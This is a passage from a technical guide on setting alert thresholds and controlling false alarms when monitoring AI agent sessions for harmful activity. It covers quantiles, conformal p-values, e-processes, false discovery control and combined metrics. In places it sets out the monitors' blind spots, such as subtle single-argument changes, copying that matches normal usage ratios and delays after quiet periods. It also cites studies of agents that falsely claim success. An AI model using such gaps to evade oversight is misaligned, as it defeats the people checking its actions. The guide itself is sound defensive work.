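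The choice between AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) depends on how people will use the scores, rather than on rarity itself. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) refutes the common claim that AUPRC is always better when harmful cases are rare. Correcting the order of two wrongly ranked neighbouring cases raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top. This emphasis on the top is helpful if people will review only the highest scores, but unhelpful if a missed case would do serious harm, because missed cases have low scores.

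McDermott and colleagues also prove that the precision-recall area can favour improvements for groups where positive cases are more common. If coding agents cause most of the company's incidents, choosing a detector by this area could improve detection for coding agents while worsening it for payroll agents. The company can check for this by measuring the true-positive rate separately for each type of agent.

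Neither curve is reliable below the smallest rate the test could measure. With the 600 harmless descriptions in *AegisUI*, that rate was 0.17%, four times the company's limit.

### A quantile of harmless scores

The simplest way to set the threshold is to score a large set of harmless sessions and choose a score that only the permitted share of them exceeds. This cutoff is called a quantile. With 100,000 harmless sessions and a false-alarm limit of 0.04%, the threshold is about the 40th-highest score.

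Naagarajan and Streif set their threshold this way, using only runs known to have succeeded, so they needed no examples of failure. This works at their limit of 10%, but their main corpus has only 64 successful runs, which is too few to identify the top 0.04% of scores.

The sessions used to set the threshold (the calibration set) should be separate from those used to train the detector, because detectors often give lower scores to their training data. The calibration set should also be recent and include the usual retries and busy periods.

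The company can't be sure that every calibration session is harmless, but a few harmful ones barely change a quantile. Suppose ten of the 100,000 sessions are harmful and eight of those score near the top. The 40th-highest score overall is then the 32nd-highest harmless score, so the false-positive rate will be about 0.03% instead of 0.04%. Harmful sessions can have a larger effect if they are also used to train the detector. When Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs to the successful ones until they made up 30%, the AUROC of a detector that compared texts fell from 0.857 to 0.753. The AUROC of a detector based on the model's internal activity hardly changed, probably because most steps in a failed run are normal.

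The company could also skip the labels and review the 50 highest scores each day. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports results this way for a detector of agents that claim success when they have failed. Flagging the top 10% of runs caught 72% of the false claims, and half the flagged runs were false alarms. Flagging the top 5% caught 51%. The strongest language-model judge in the comparison caught 13% and 6%, respectively.

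Ranking keeps the workload constant, but reviewers must wait until the end of the day to know which scores are highest. They will also see only 50 sessions, even on a day with 200 attacks. A fixed threshold produces extra alerts on such a day, which is a useful warning.

### An extreme-value fit to the tail

If the company has only 10,000 harmless sessions, about four of them lie above the right threshold, and their scores depend heavily on chance. Extreme-value theory uses more of the data by fitting a curve to the highest few hundred scores and extending it. Researchers developed much of this theory after the North Sea flood of 1953, when Dutch engineers had to decide how high to build dikes against storms worse than any on record.

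Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, describe a method for monitoring data:

1. Choose a fairly high starting level t, such as the score that 2% of sessions exceed.
2. For each session above t, calculate how far its score exceeds t.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to these excesses. It has a scale β, which describes their typical size, and a shape γ, which describes how slowly very large ones die out.
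4. Choose the share q of harmless sessions that may raise an alert, and calculate the threshold:

threshold = t + (β/γ) × ((q × n/N)^(−γ) − 1)

Here n is the number of sessions and N is the number that score above t. Suppose 200 of the company's 10,000 sessions score above t = 3, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1. For q = 0.04%, q × n/N is 0.02 and the threshold is about 5.4.

The method works for many distributions of scores, because the tails of most common distributions come to resemble one of a few shapes. But the shape is hard to estimate. If the true γ in this example is 0.25, which is a plausible error with 200 excesses, a threshold of 5.4 produces about 86 false alerts a day instead of 40. Like the bootstrap, a fitted curve can't correct for a sample that doesn't include a quarter-end.

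Siffer and colleagues tested their method on network traffic that contained scans, in which attackers send many connection requests to find open ports. They measured the share of connection requests in 50-millisecond windows, calibrated the threshold on 1,000 windows from one day and ran the method on the next day's traffic. They set q to 0.01% and flagged all the traffic in any window above the threshold. This caught 86% of the malicious traffic flows, with a false-positive rate just under 4%. That rate is for individual flows, including harmless ones that shared a window with an attack, whereas the 0.01% limit applied to windows. If the company sets its limit for hours but reviewers read sessions, the share of harmless sessions flagged could also be much higher than the limit.

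*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) describes a more recent version for spacecraft data, with added safeguards. It requires at least 30 excesses before fitting the curve, which means 1,500 calibration scores if the top 2% count as excesses. It also limits changes in the threshold to 5% from one window to the next. There are no published results for either method on agent sessions.

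### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value compares a new session directly with the calibration set:

p = (1 + number of calibration sessions that score at least as high)/(n + 1)

If three of 9,999 calibration sessions score at least as high as the new one, p is 4/10,000, or 0.0004. The company can raise an alert whenever p is 0.0004 or lower. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain that this limits the false-positive rate to 0.04% for any scoring method, if new harmless sessions come from the same distribution as the calibration sessions. This alert rule is a quantile threshold with a small correction for sample size, but p-values also put different detectors' scores on one scale.

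With n calibration sessions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so p can reach 0.0004 only if n is at least 2,499. With exactly 2,499, a session raises an alert only if it scores higher than every calibration session.

The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but the company has only one. With 2,499 sessions, the threshold depends entirely on the single highest score, which might be unusually low. About one company in 20 would have a false-positive rate above 0.12%, or more than 120 false alerts a day instead of 40. With 99,999 sessions, an equally unlucky company would get about 51.

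Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that make the limit hold for most calibration sets, for example 95% of them. With this adjustment, the detector catches fewer harmful sessions. Their method also gives an upper bound on the false-positive rate that holds at every threshold at once, so the company can choose a threshold after looking at the scores without invalidating the bound. If the company tests thousands of sessions a day and wants to limit the share of alerts that are false, it needs a further correction.

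### How many sessions are enough

| Purpose | Harmless sessions needed |
|---|---|
| Fit an extreme-value curve to 30 excesses above the top 2% | 1,500 |
| Make a conformal p-value of 0.0004 possible | 2,499 |
| Show that the false-positive rate is below 0.04%, if no false alarms occur | 7,500 |
| Estimate the 0.04% quantile so that the actual rate is typically within about 16% of the target | 100,000 |

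The 7,500 comes from the 3/n bound described earlier. After 7,500 independent sessions without a false alarm, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.04%.

Even a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.01%, a quarter of the limit, would fail this test about half the time because it would raise at least one false alarm. With 100,000 sessions, the company can allow up to 29 false alarms and still conclude that the rate is below 0.04%. People would have to check only the sessions that raised alerts, not all 100,000 traces.

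The calibration set, like the baseline, should cover several whole weeks, even though the company produces 100,000 sessions a day. Sessions from a single day are also more likely to share a user or a fault, so they are less independent.

Setting a separate threshold for each agent takes far longer. One agent handles 200 sessions a day, so collecting 2,499 takes about 12 days and collecting 100,000 takes 500 days. A practical compromise is to score each session against its own agent's baseline, then pool the scores from all agents to set one threshold. The company should check that a few agents with heavy-tailed scores don't use up most of the daily reviews.

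### Different thresholds for logging, review and stopping

A threshold based on 50 reviews a day takes no account of what a harmful session costs. Suppose acting on a session costs C if the session is harmless and saves B if it is harmful. If the probability of harm is p, acting is worthwhile when the expected saving exceeds the expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(B + C)

The more costly or disruptive a response is, therefore, the higher its threshold should be. The company might log the session by storing the complete trace, send it to a reviewer, or stop the agent automatically and then review the session. Each response includes the cheaper ones, so the rule uses the extra cost and extra saving compared with the row above. The amounts are invented.

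| Response | Cost if harmless | Saving if harmful | Extra cost | Extra saving | Minimum probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $0.10 | $200 | $0.10 | $200 | 0.05% |
| Review | $20 | $2,000 | $19.90 | $1,800 | 1.1% |
| Stop and review | $320 | $3,000 | $300 | $1,000 | 23% |

To turn these probabilities into scores, the company needs the probability of harm at each score. This is lower than the precision, because precision also counts the sessions far above the threshold. For the bell-curve detector, the rule gives these results:

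| Response | Threshold | Harmless sessions a day | Harmful sessions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 2.09 | 1,820 | 8.6 |
| Review | 3.07 | 107 | 5.4 |
| Stop and review | 4.11 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Each row counts every session above that threshold, so the reviews include the stopped sessions. Under the rule, the company should review about 112 sessions a day. If it has capacity for only 50, it would review only those with at least roughly a 2.5% chance of harm, even though reviewing sessions down to 1.1% would pay for itself. If the cost estimates are right, that is a reason to hire more reviewers.

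The cost estimates may well be wrong, because one leaked customer database could cost more than a thousand ordinary mistakes combined, and an average saving doesn't show this. The company could use separate estimates for agents that can make payments or reach confidential data. If stopping a payroll agent in a harmful session saves an extra $30,000 instead of $1,000, the minimum probability for an automatic stop falls from 23% to 1%.

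The probabilities are uncertain too, because the company has few labelled harmful sessions from which to estimate them. It should therefore be cautious about automatic stops at first. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their monitor to rank runs for review, not to replace review. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes its detector as a triage signal because half of its alerts are false even when it flags only a tenth of runs. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative.

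### A trial run with planted attacks

Before relying on the threshold, the company can run the detector on live sessions for several weeks without letting it stop agents or send urgent alerts. The detector records every score, and reviewers check the sessions that would have raised an alert. They should still respond to any real theft they find.

The trial shows how many alerts arrive on an ordinary day and on the busiest day. If the threshold produces 120 alerts a day instead of 50, the company can use the recorded scores to find a better one without repeating the trial. It should then check the new threshold on sessions from a later week, because a threshold usually looks better on the sessions used to choose it than on new ones.

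The trial gives little information about the harmful sessions that the detector misses. With a true-positive rate of 43%, about six harmful sessions a day raise no alert, among nearly 100,000 others. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions from one day, they would have only about a 6% chance of finding at least one of the six.

Testers can solve part of this problem by staging attacks on working agents and counting how many raise an alert. The attacks use invented customer records and outside destinations that the company controls. They should include subtle ones like the attack on invoice 4471, and the people who adjust the detector shouldn't know the details in advance.

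Suppose the detector catches 40 of 50 planted attacks. The estimated true-positive rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. But if it caught 38 of 40 bulk thefts and only 2 of 10 attacks that changed a single argument, the 80% mostly reflects the mix of attacks the testers chose. Real attackers might prefer single-argument changes, for which the detection rate is only 20%. With ten cases, the interval for that rate runs from about 6% to 51%, so the company would need to test more of these attacks before trusting the estimate.

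Planted cases also cover only attacks the testers thought of, so the true-positive rate for unfamiliar attacks could be much lower. The company should label the planted sessions and keep them out of later baselines and calibration sets.

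## Limiting false alarms when tests are repeated and run in parallel

Suppose the company tests 20 metrics for each of its 500 agents every hour, with limits at three standard deviations. That makes 240,000 tests a day. If the readings are normally distributed, 0.27% of them cross a limit by chance, so the company gets about 650 false alarms a day. With the heavy-tailed readings described earlier, which give a false alarm every 76 tests, it would get about 3,200.

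Running a single CUSUM on each agent greatly reduces false alarms but still leaves too many. An average run length of 465 hours means one false alarm every 19 days per agent, or 26 a day across 500 agents, which would take up half of the company's 50 daily reviews.

### Why repeated checking raises the error rate

A significance test with a 5% error rate gives a false alarm 5% of the time if someone collects a fixed amount of data and tests it once. A monitoring system usually repeats the test after every reading and acts on the first alarm, so each look adds another chance of error. If ten looks used separate data, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. When each look adds new data to the old, the looks overlap and the error rate grows more slowly:

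| Looks at the growing data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |

With unlimited looks, the chance of a false alarm reaches 100%, because random variation eventually carries the average past any fixed number of standard errors. The same problem arises when people use the results so far to decide when to stop. Xie therefore recommends "anytime-valid" methods, which remain valid whenever someone looks.

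Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the effect in pipelines where one language model grades the output of another. The readings arrived one at a time, as agent metrics do, although these pipelines were not agents. To check whether the grading model itself had changed, Li had it regrade items from a fixed set of 200 that people had already graded. It did about 240 of these regradings in each stream of 1,200 items. Li ran each detector on 60 streams with no change and 60 in which a new, slightly more lenient version of the grading model took over after item 300.

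The table shows results for a dataset of assistant responses and a dataset of summaries. The Page–Hinkley test is closely related to the CUSUM.

| Detector | False alarms, responses | False alarms, summaries | Change detected, responses | Change detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test at 5%, repeated after every reading | 75% | 67% | 73% | 83% |
| Page–Hinkley, calibrated to 10% | 8% | 3% | 8% | 40% |
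| E-process, limited to 10% | 3% | 3% | 97% | 83% |

The z-test's detection rates mean very little. On the responses, the test raised an alarm before the change in 16 of the 60 streams and after the change in the other 44. But it also raised an alarm in 45 of the 60 streams where nothing changed, so about 29 of the 44 alarms after the change would probably have happened anyway.

The calibrated Page–Hinkley test kept its false alarms within the limit, but it missed most of the subtle changes and needed 60 extra streams for calibration. The e-process, described below, needed no calibration streams, but its median delay on the responses was 498 items. The comparison has a single author, whose own method performed best, and a Page–Hinkley test with different settings might have done better. The z-test's failure is more convincing because theory predicts it.

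### Betting against the baseline

An e-process treats monitoring as a betting game. The bettor starts with $1 and, before each reading, bets that it will be higher than the baseline predicts. The game is fair if the baseline is correct, so the bettor can't expect to make money. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the baseline no longer holds. The bettor's wealth at any point is an e-value, which is never negative and averages at most 1 if the baseline is correct.

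For readings x between 0 and 1 with a baseline average of m, the update rule is

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(x − m))

where λ is the size of the bet. The bettor can base λ on past readings but must choose it before seeing the next one. It can't exceed 1/m, or a reading of zero would make the wealth negative.

Suppose an agent has at least one access denial in 10% of normal hours. Let x be 1 for an hour with a denial and 0 for an hour without one, and let λ be 3.33. A denial then multiplies the wealth by 4, and an hour without one multiplies it by 2/3. In normal operation, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the expected wealth stays constant.

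| Hour | Denial? | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 2/3 | $0.67 |
| 2 | Yes | 4 | $2.67 |
| 3 | No | 2/3 | $1.78 |
| 4 | Yes | 4 | $7.11 |
| 5 | Yes | 4 | $28.44 |

To limit the chance of a false alarm to α, the company raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. With α = 5%, the threshold is $20 and the alarm comes in hour 5.

To see why this works at every look, suppose the bettor quits on reaching $20. If more than 5% of games reached $20 under the baseline, the average final wealth would be more than 0.05 × $20 = $1, which is impossible in a fair game that starts with $1. This result, called Ville's inequality, covers the whole game, so the company can check the wealth after every reading and stop whenever it likes.

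The bet of 3.33 is best for detecting a rise in the share of hours with a denial from 10% to 40%. After such a rise, the wealth typically grows by about 36% an hour and takes around 10 hours to go from $1 to $20. A bettor who doesn't know the size of the change can adjust λ as evidence builds, as Li's e-process does.

The guarantee requires that the expected value of the next reading, given everything seen so far, be no higher than m. The readings don't have to be independent or follow a bell curve. If one denial makes another more likely in the next hour, the bettor can profit from ordinary clusters of denials and the guarantee fails. It also fails if the baseline is wrong. If denials actually occur in 12% of normal hours, the 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm becomes about 9%.

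*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) sets similar conditions for an e-process meant to detect theft of a model's parameters. The calibration data must come from a period when the server was known to be harmless, and the prompts, model, hardware and serving software must stay the same afterwards. The false-alarm guarantee applies to deviations that begin after calibration.

### Limiting whether false alarms happen or how often

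The $20 threshold limits the chance that the monitor will ever raise a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) uses this standard to define a valid monitor. A minimum average run length is a weaker guarantee because it allows repeated false alarms if they are far enough apart. With an e-process at 5% on each of 500 agents, the company should expect at most 25 agents ever to have a false alarm, whereas the CUSUMs give 26 false alarms every day.

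The stricter guarantee makes late changes harder to detect, because the bettor loses money while nothing is happening. After a day without denials, $1 has shrunk to $0.00006, and the bettor would then need ten straight hours with denials to reach $20.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new $1 bet at every reading and adding up the wealth from all the bets:

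new total = (old total + 1) × (1 + λ(x − m))

This total is called an e-detector. It is about $2 after a day without denials, and four straight hours with denials raise it to $852. Raising an alarm when the total reaches 1/α guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α, so a threshold of $500 gives an average of at least 500 hours between false alarms.

Taking the largest bet instead of the sum gives a form of CUSUM. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the company can't calibrate the threshold, because the sum detects changes at least as quickly at the same threshold and has the same guarantee. They demonstrated the method on eight seasons of basketball scores, assuming only that no game's margin exceeded 80 points, and it detected the Cleveland Cavaliers' improvement during the 2014–15 season.

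The company can restart the bets and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm if later bets get smaller stakes and all the stakes add up to no more than $1. In one schedule, the bet that starts at hour j gets 1/(j(j + 1)) dollars. The bet that starts after four weeks gets about 1/450,000 of a dollar, which adds roughly 42 hours to the time needed to detect a rise to 40%. Later changes take even longer to detect. The stricter guarantee therefore suits sessions, which end, and e-detectors are a better fit for agents that the company monitors for months.

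### Testing a session after every step

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applied a sequential test to agents. It uses a verifier, a model that scores each step of a run by how likely the run is to end in a correct answer. After each step, E-valuator calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. If these ratios were exact, they would form an e-process, and raising an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α would mean that at most a share α of successful runs ever raise one.

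In practice the ratios have to be learned from labelled runs, so they contain errors. E-valuator therefore sets its threshold using a separate set of successful runs:

1. Calculate the ratio after every step of each run and record the highest.
2. Sort these maximum values.
3. Choose a threshold high enough that, with a stated confidence, at most a share α of new successful runs will exceed it.

The guarantee is weaker than Ville's because an unlucky calibration set can still produce a threshold that is too low. But *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that the calibrated threshold can catch substantially more failures than a threshold of 1/α.

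The researchers tested six datasets of mathematics and general questions, using two agents with tools and one model that reasons step by step. These are the results on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA with the false-alarm limit set to 40%:

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw scores | 60% | 84% |
| Likelihood ratios with a version of the 1/α threshold | 41% | 84% |
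| Verifier's scores with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

On a set of mathematics problems, stopping runs that E-valuator flagged kept 86% of the original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. The relative drops in accuracy and token use are almost equal, so whether stopping these runs is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

A false-alarm rate of 31% may be acceptable when a false alarm only restarts a maths problem, but it would give the company about 31,000 false alerts a day. At a limit of 0.04%, the method's usual settings would require about 28,000 harmless sessions for calibration. With fewer, the threshold becomes infinite and the detector never raises an alarm. The company has enough harmless sessions, but it would also need labelled harmful ones to learn the ratios. Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on wrong answers and leave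 the detection of harmful runs to future work.

### Letting the monitor choose what to watch

Most of the methods so far require the company to choose its metrics in advance. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lets the bettor choose a new metric before every reading. For example, the bettor can train a classifier to tell recent data from older data, then bet that the next item will resemble the recent data. The game stays fair because the bettor chooses each metric before the next item arrives.

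The monitor needs the metric's average in normal data to settle each bet. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from a calibration set, so the guaranteed run length holds only approximately. In their tests, 30 calibration items were enough to keep false alarms close to or below the intended rate.

The method was tested on restaurant reviews, photographs of birds and clinical notes drafted by an AI system. In the review test, the share of reviews that mentioned atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest monitor used yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model, and the question it selected was whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. A human reviewer can also see from such a question what has changed. On the clinical notes, where a model update changed the structure of whole documents, monitors that used numerical summaries of the text did better.

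None of these tests involved agents. The theory also assumes independent readings, which agents rarely produce. The method might detect that an agent has gradually started to put confidential prices in its emails, but it could easily miss a single leak like the one on invoice 4471, because the bettor needs time to learn what changed.

### Correcting for ten tests at once

A p-value is the chance of getting a reading at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed. Suppose the company tests one metric on ten agents in the same hour and gets these p-values, sorted from smallest to largest:

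| Rank | p-value | 5% test without correction | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | alert | 0.005: alert | 0.005: alert |
| 2 | 0.004 | alert | 0.005: alert | 0.010: alert |
| 3 | 0.017 | alert | 0.005 | 0.015: alert |
| 4 | 0.018 | alert | 0.005 | 0.020: alert |
| 5 | 0.024 | alert | 0.005 | 0.025: alert |
| 6 | 0.049 | alert | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.21 | | 0.005 | 0.035 |
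| 8 | 0.38 | | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.62 | | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.87 | | 0.005 | 0.050 |

The **Bonferroni correction** divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. Here each p-value must be at most 0.05/10 = 0.005, so the company gets two alerts. The chance of any false alert among the ten tests is at most 5%. Li used the same correction for his e-process on the assistant responses. He ran ten bets in parallel, so each had to reach $100 instead of $10 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at most 10%.

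The **Benjamini–Hochberg procedure** limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alerts that are false. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k whose p-value is at most k × 0.05/10, and flags everything up to that rank. Here that is rank 5, so the company gets five alerts. They include rank 3, even though its p-value of 0.017 is above its own limit of 0.015.

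Checking 20 metrics for each of 500 agents takes 10,000 tests an hour. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.000005 for an alert, which puts the limits at about 4.6 standard deviations. For the 200-call agent, the upper limit rises from 260 calls to 291, so an hour with 280 calls no longer raises an alert.

Benjamini–Hochberg would flag the hour with 280 calls only if at least 13 of the 10,000 readings were at least as extreme. That could happen when a broken database affects many agents, but the procedure does little to help detect an attack on one agent. For rare attacks, the two procedures give almost the same results.

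A procedure that limits the false discovery rate to 5% each hour can still produce mostly false alerts over time, because hours with no alerts count as having a false share of zero. In 1,000 hours with a single real attack, about 50 hours could contain a false alert and the procedure would still meet its limit. Even if the procedure caught the attack, only about one alert in 51 would be real.

### When the metrics depend on each other

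The expected number of false alarms is 650 a day whether or not the metrics are related, but dependence between metrics changes how the alarms are grouped. If an agent's 20 metrics always moved together, the alarms would all fall in about 32 agent-hours a day, with 20 alarms in each.

The Bonferroni correction's guarantee holds however the tests depend on each other, but the correction is stricter than necessary when metrics are correlated. Calls, tokens and bytes often rise together, and dividing the error rate by three treats them as three separate chances of a false alarm. Merging each agent's metrics into one score before testing would cut the number of tests from 10,000 an hour to 500.

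The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence. For ten tests, it divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9, so only the first alert in the example remains. Even when the average share of false alerts is controlled, related metrics can produce many quiet hours followed by one with dozens of false alerts.

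### Controlling false discoveries over time

Benjamini–Hochberg requires all the p-values before any decision is made. *Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control* (2020) explains that in online testing, each decision must come before the next reading arrives, and the error rate must stay within its limit throughout.

Online methods usually treat the permitted error as a budget that each test spends and each alert partly refills. In a simple rule called LOND, the limit for test i can be

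0.05 × (1 + number of earlier alerts)/(i(i + 1))

A p-value of 0.004 raises an alert on the second test, where the limit is at least 0.0083. On the tenth test, after one earlier alert, the limit is 0.0009 and the same p-value raises no alert. After an hour of 10,000 tests without alerts, the limit is about 0.0000000005. Other schedules lower the limit more slowly, but the budget is finite, so long quiet periods always make later attacks harder to detect.

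*Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier rules lose power in this way when anomalies are rare and readings depend on one another. It proposes rules designed to keep detecting anomalies under those conditions. *e-GAI* (2025) builds a similar budget from e-values instead of p-values.

Ordinary control charts still conflict with false-discovery control. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that a detector with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing ever changes. If nothing changes and the company acts on the first alarm, 100% of its alerts are false, however long the average run length is.

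Their solution allows more error the longer the company expects to monitor. To limit the false discovery rate to 5% over a week of 168 hourly readings, it would run an e-detector on each of the 500 agents and flag r of them if the r-th highest total is at least

500 × 168/(0.05 × r) = 1,680,000/r

The company can then report at any time during the week, including at the first alert. In simulations with 100 data streams, this method found more real changes, and reported sooner, than a CUSUM method adjusted to give a similar guarantee. The e-detector method also allows agents to be busy at the same time. But if errors from one agent predict errors from another in the next hour, each e-detector must account for that.

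Another approach limits the false discovery rate separately at each fixed time, with thresholds that rise as monitoring continues. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of the field, changes that occur late can then take a long time to detect.

### The cost in detection time

The next table compares the methods for one metric on each of the 500 agents, assuming independent, normally distributed readings. The delay is the average time to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation in one agent, such as from 200 to 220 calls an hour.

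| Method | False alarms in a quiet week | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma limits | 227 | 44 hours |
| Bonferroni limits, at most a 5% chance of error each hour | 8 | 520 hours |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 181 | 10 hours |
| CUSUM, h = 8 | 9 | 16 hours |
| E-detectors with the weekly 5% limit | at most a 5% chance of any | roughly 29 hours |

The Shewhart chart is already slow to detect lasting shifts, and Bonferroni limits make it much slower. Raising the CUSUM's threshold from 5 to 8 removes about 95% of its false alarms and adds only six hours to the detection delay. The e-detectors' longer delay comes mainly from the strict limit, since an equally strict CUSUM for detecting rises would take about 25 hours.

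If the company runs the CUSUM with h = 8 on all 20 metrics, it can expect about 25 false alarms a day. Raising h to 9 would reduce that to about nine a day and add another two hours to the delay.

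## Combining several metrics into one score

If the company combined each agent's 20 metrics into one score before testing, its 650 false alarms a day would fall to about 32. A combined score can also reveal a change too small to show up in any one metric.

### How weak signals add up

Suppose an attack raises ten of an agent's metrics by one standard deviation each. Each increase is well below an alert limit of three standard deviations. But if the metrics vary independently in normal operation, their random variations partly cancel when added, so the sum of their z-scores has a standard deviation of only √10, or about 3.2. The attack raises the sum by 10, which is about 3.2 of its standard deviations and enough for an alert.

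Less of the random variation cancels when metrics normally rise and fall together. Correlation, written ρ (rho), measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the metrics move in exact proportion. If each pair of n metrics has the same correlation, then

combined z-score = sum of z-scores/√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the same attack gives a combined z-score of only 1.35, and adding more metrics of this kind could never raise it above 1.41. With a correlation of 1, the ten metrics are copies of one another, so the combined score is 1, the same as for a single metric. Calls, tokens and bytes all measure how busy an agent is, so adding a different kind of metric, such as new destinations, will usually help more than adding a fourth measure of volume.

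A plain sum also requires someone to decide in advance which direction is suspicious for each metric. An unexpected rise in one metric can cancel out an unexpected fall in another.

### The Mahalanobis distance and Hotelling's T-squared

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of readings is from the average, allowing for how the metrics normally move together. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

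Here x is the list of readings, μ is the list of baseline averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of each metric's variance and of how each pair varies together. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. For two metrics expressed as z-scores, the formula becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − ρ²)

Suppose the 200-call agent averages 400,000 tokens an hour, with a standard deviation of 50,000, and its calls and tokens have a correlation of 0.9. The table compares two hours that each have 240 calls, two standard deviations above average.

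| Calls | Tokens | z-scores | D² | Chance of a value this high in normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 500,000 | +2 and +2 | 0.8/0.19 = 4.2 | 12% |
| 240 | 300,000 | +2 and −2 | 15.2/0.19 = 80 | practically zero |

Neither metric crosses a three-sigma limit in either hour. In the first hour, the agent is just busy. In the second, it makes many calls but uses few tokens, which is very unusual for this agent. It might be stuck in a loop of short, failing calls, or another program might be calling the tools with the agent's credentials, which would add calls without using the agent's tokens.

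The two distances differ so much because the sum of the two z-scores normally has a standard deviation of 1.95, while their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.45. In the first hour, the sum is 4, or 2.05 standard deviations. In the second hour, the difference is 4, or 8.9 standard deviations. Squaring these figures gives 4.2 and 80.

Hotelling's T-squared is the same squared distance, calculated with averages and covariances estimated from baseline data. If the readings follow a joint normal distribution and the baseline is large, T-squared follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent z-scores. For two metrics, the limit for a false-alarm rate α is 2 ln(1/α), which is 11.8 for the usual 0.27%.

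### What a joint limit adds and removes

With a limit of 11.8, calls and tokens can both rise by 3.3 standard deviations without an alarm, but a change of 0.8 standard deviations each in opposite directions triggers one. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (Nascimento, Batista and colleagues, 2026) explains that, compared with separate limits, a joint limit adds alarms for readings that are individually ordinary but don't fit together, and removes alarms for readings that cross a separate limit but fit the usual relationship. A joint limit detects a change faster only if the change produces more of the added alarms than of the removed ones.

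A combined score that discounts metrics rising together in their normal proportion can reduce false alarms at the end of the quarter, when calls and tokens both rise for a harmless reason. But it can also miss an agent that is copying files in bulk, if the copying uses calls and tokens in that same proportion. A company that worries about bulk copying should keep a separate limit on bytes sent, though this will cause some extra false alarms.

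T-squared uses only the latest readings, so, like a Shewhart chart, it is slow to detect small, lasting changes. *Feature Reconstruction and Monitoring of Load Test Data under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026) uses a multivariate EWMA, which smooths each metric before calculating the distance. With λ = 1, this is the same as the T-squared chart. With λ = 0.2, a lasting shift eventually makes the squared distance about nine times as large as it would be without smoothing.

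Like the charts for single metrics, both can give the wrong false-alarm rate if the data aren't normally distributed or if successive readings resemble one another. To avoid assuming normal data, Nascimento and colleagues fit a suitable distribution to each metric and link these with a copula, a function that describes how the metrics depend on one another. Their chart raises an alarm when the resulting joint probability density is too low. It still assumes that readings are independent after accounting for known influences, and they tested it on water quality and thermostats.

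### Voting rules

A simpler method is to raise an alert when at least two of three metrics cross their limits. Suppose each metric flags 1% of harmless sessions and 60% of harmful ones. If the metrics are independent within each group, the two rates for the vote are

false-positive rate = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%

true-positive rate = 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 65%

The vote catches slightly more harmful sessions than a single metric and removes about 97% of the false alarms. These are the results for the company with 100,000 sessions a day, ten of them harmful:

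| Rule | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One metric alone | 1% | 60% | 1,000 | 6.0 |
| Any of three | 3.0% | 94% | 2,970 | 9.4 |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 65% | 30 | 6.5 |
| All three | 0.0001% | 22% | 0.1 | 2.2 |

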